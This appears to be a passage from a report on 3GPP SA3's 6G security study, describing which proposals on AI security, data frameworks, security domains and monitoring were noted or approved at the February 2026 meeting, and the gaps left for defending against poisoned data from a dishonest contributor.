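Safeguards at a boundary between companies work best when both sides follow the same standard. 3GPP's security group, SA3, is studying 6G's security needs in TR 33.801-01, *Study on Security for the 6G System* (2026). The February 2026 draft divides the subject into seven areas, none of which is about AI: the overall security architecture, the radio network, connections between devices and the core, connections within and between core networks, subscriber authentication, access for outside applications, and data collection for security monitoring.

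Huawei, its subsidiary HiSilicon and Lenovo had already proposed an AI area in October 2025, in 3GPP's *Adding Security area for AI/ML security* (2025). By the February meeting in Goa, 14 organisations, including Nokia, Ericsson, Huawei, ZTE and China Mobile, supported a joint version, 3GPP's *SA#NEW- AI Security* (2026). The group "noted" the joint proposal, which in 3GPP means it did not adopt it.

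3GPP's *Tdoc List* (2026), the record of decisions at that meeting, shows what happened to this and other proposals that could help against a dishonest contributor:

| Proposal | How it could help | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Area on AI security | An obvious place for rules on poisoning | Noted |
| Area on the security of 6G's data framework | Could cover how networks collect and store training data | Noted |
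| Area on data collection for security monitoring | Could supply evidence for checking reports | Approved |
| Key issue on security domains | Could define what a partly untrusted domain may do | Approved, but almost empty |
| Key issue on fast radio control messages | Could protect commands to return to conventional operation | Approved, with threats still to be written |

A *key issue* is a problem the study has agreed to examine. The one on security domains is the most relevant to subnetworks. InterDigital, a wireless research company, drafted it, and according to the summary in 3GPP's *SA#1* (2026), it would include security requirements and a discussion of the threats. The version in the February draft has one sentence of explanation and only "N/A" under both threats and requirements.

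The key issue on control messages matters because Lin would use such messages to switch learned functions on and off. In 5G, encryption takes place at a higher layer and does not cover these messages. An outsider who could forge one might keep a bad model running.

Of the approved areas, security monitoring comes closest to helping with poisoning. Nine organisations proposed it, including AT&T, Deutsche Telekom and the US National Security Agency. It covers data from the core, the management system and the messages that devices already send to the network, and will not introduce new device messages for this purpose. An operator could use the data to look for contradictions between a factory's reports and the operator's own records, but the draft does not yet describe such a check.

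At the same meeting, the group made more progress on a related 5G specification for detecting security events. It approved rules, proposed by eight large operators, for spotting unexpected configuration changes and unexpected message patterns between core functions. The rules would help reveal an intruder like those at KT, but a factory that sends false numbers in the usual format and at the usual times would not trigger them.

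Companies also disagreed about the more basic question of which kinds of attacker the study should consider. Ten organisations, including Nokia, Huawei and Samsung, wanted to remove the draft's annex for describing them, while nine, including Ericsson, Vodafone and T-Mobile, wanted to keep it. The group postponed its decision and asked Ericsson to bring an example to the next meeting. If the annex lists only outsiders and impostors, authentication will look like a sufficient defence, but if it includes an authenticated company that lies, the study will have to consider the content of the data.

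A similar argument arose over a 5G study of base stations mounted on vehicles, which reach the core through another cell's radio link and resemble the subnetworks planned for 6G. The group had agreed to study how to detect a compromised base station, but Nokia and Samsung complained in the minutes that other companies then objected to proposals for doing so. One of the rejected proposals would have tracked the base stations' locations. Ericsson objected to another because it looked like implementation advice. The group approved a solution from Huawei under the same key issue. Some companies may believe that detection is a matter for operators and equipment makers, and that the standard should cover only protocols.

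The decision on AI probably postponed the new area rather than rejecting it. The joint proposal would have tied the area to the AI mechanisms in 3GPP's architecture study, and 3GPP had not yet chosen between that study's designs for AI in the core. In April, Ericsson still expected SA3 to define security standards for AI systems alongside the other 6G studies. Later meetings may therefore have added the area.

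Adding it would not by itself settle how to handle a dishonest contributor. The joint proposal refers only to the "security and privacy aspects" of AI mechanisms, does not mention poisoning, and leaves the threats and key issues blank. Some useful requirements would not depend on where the AI is placed in the core. For instance, 3GPP could require an operator to test each new version of a shared model on data from several owners and to keep an earlier version ready to restore.
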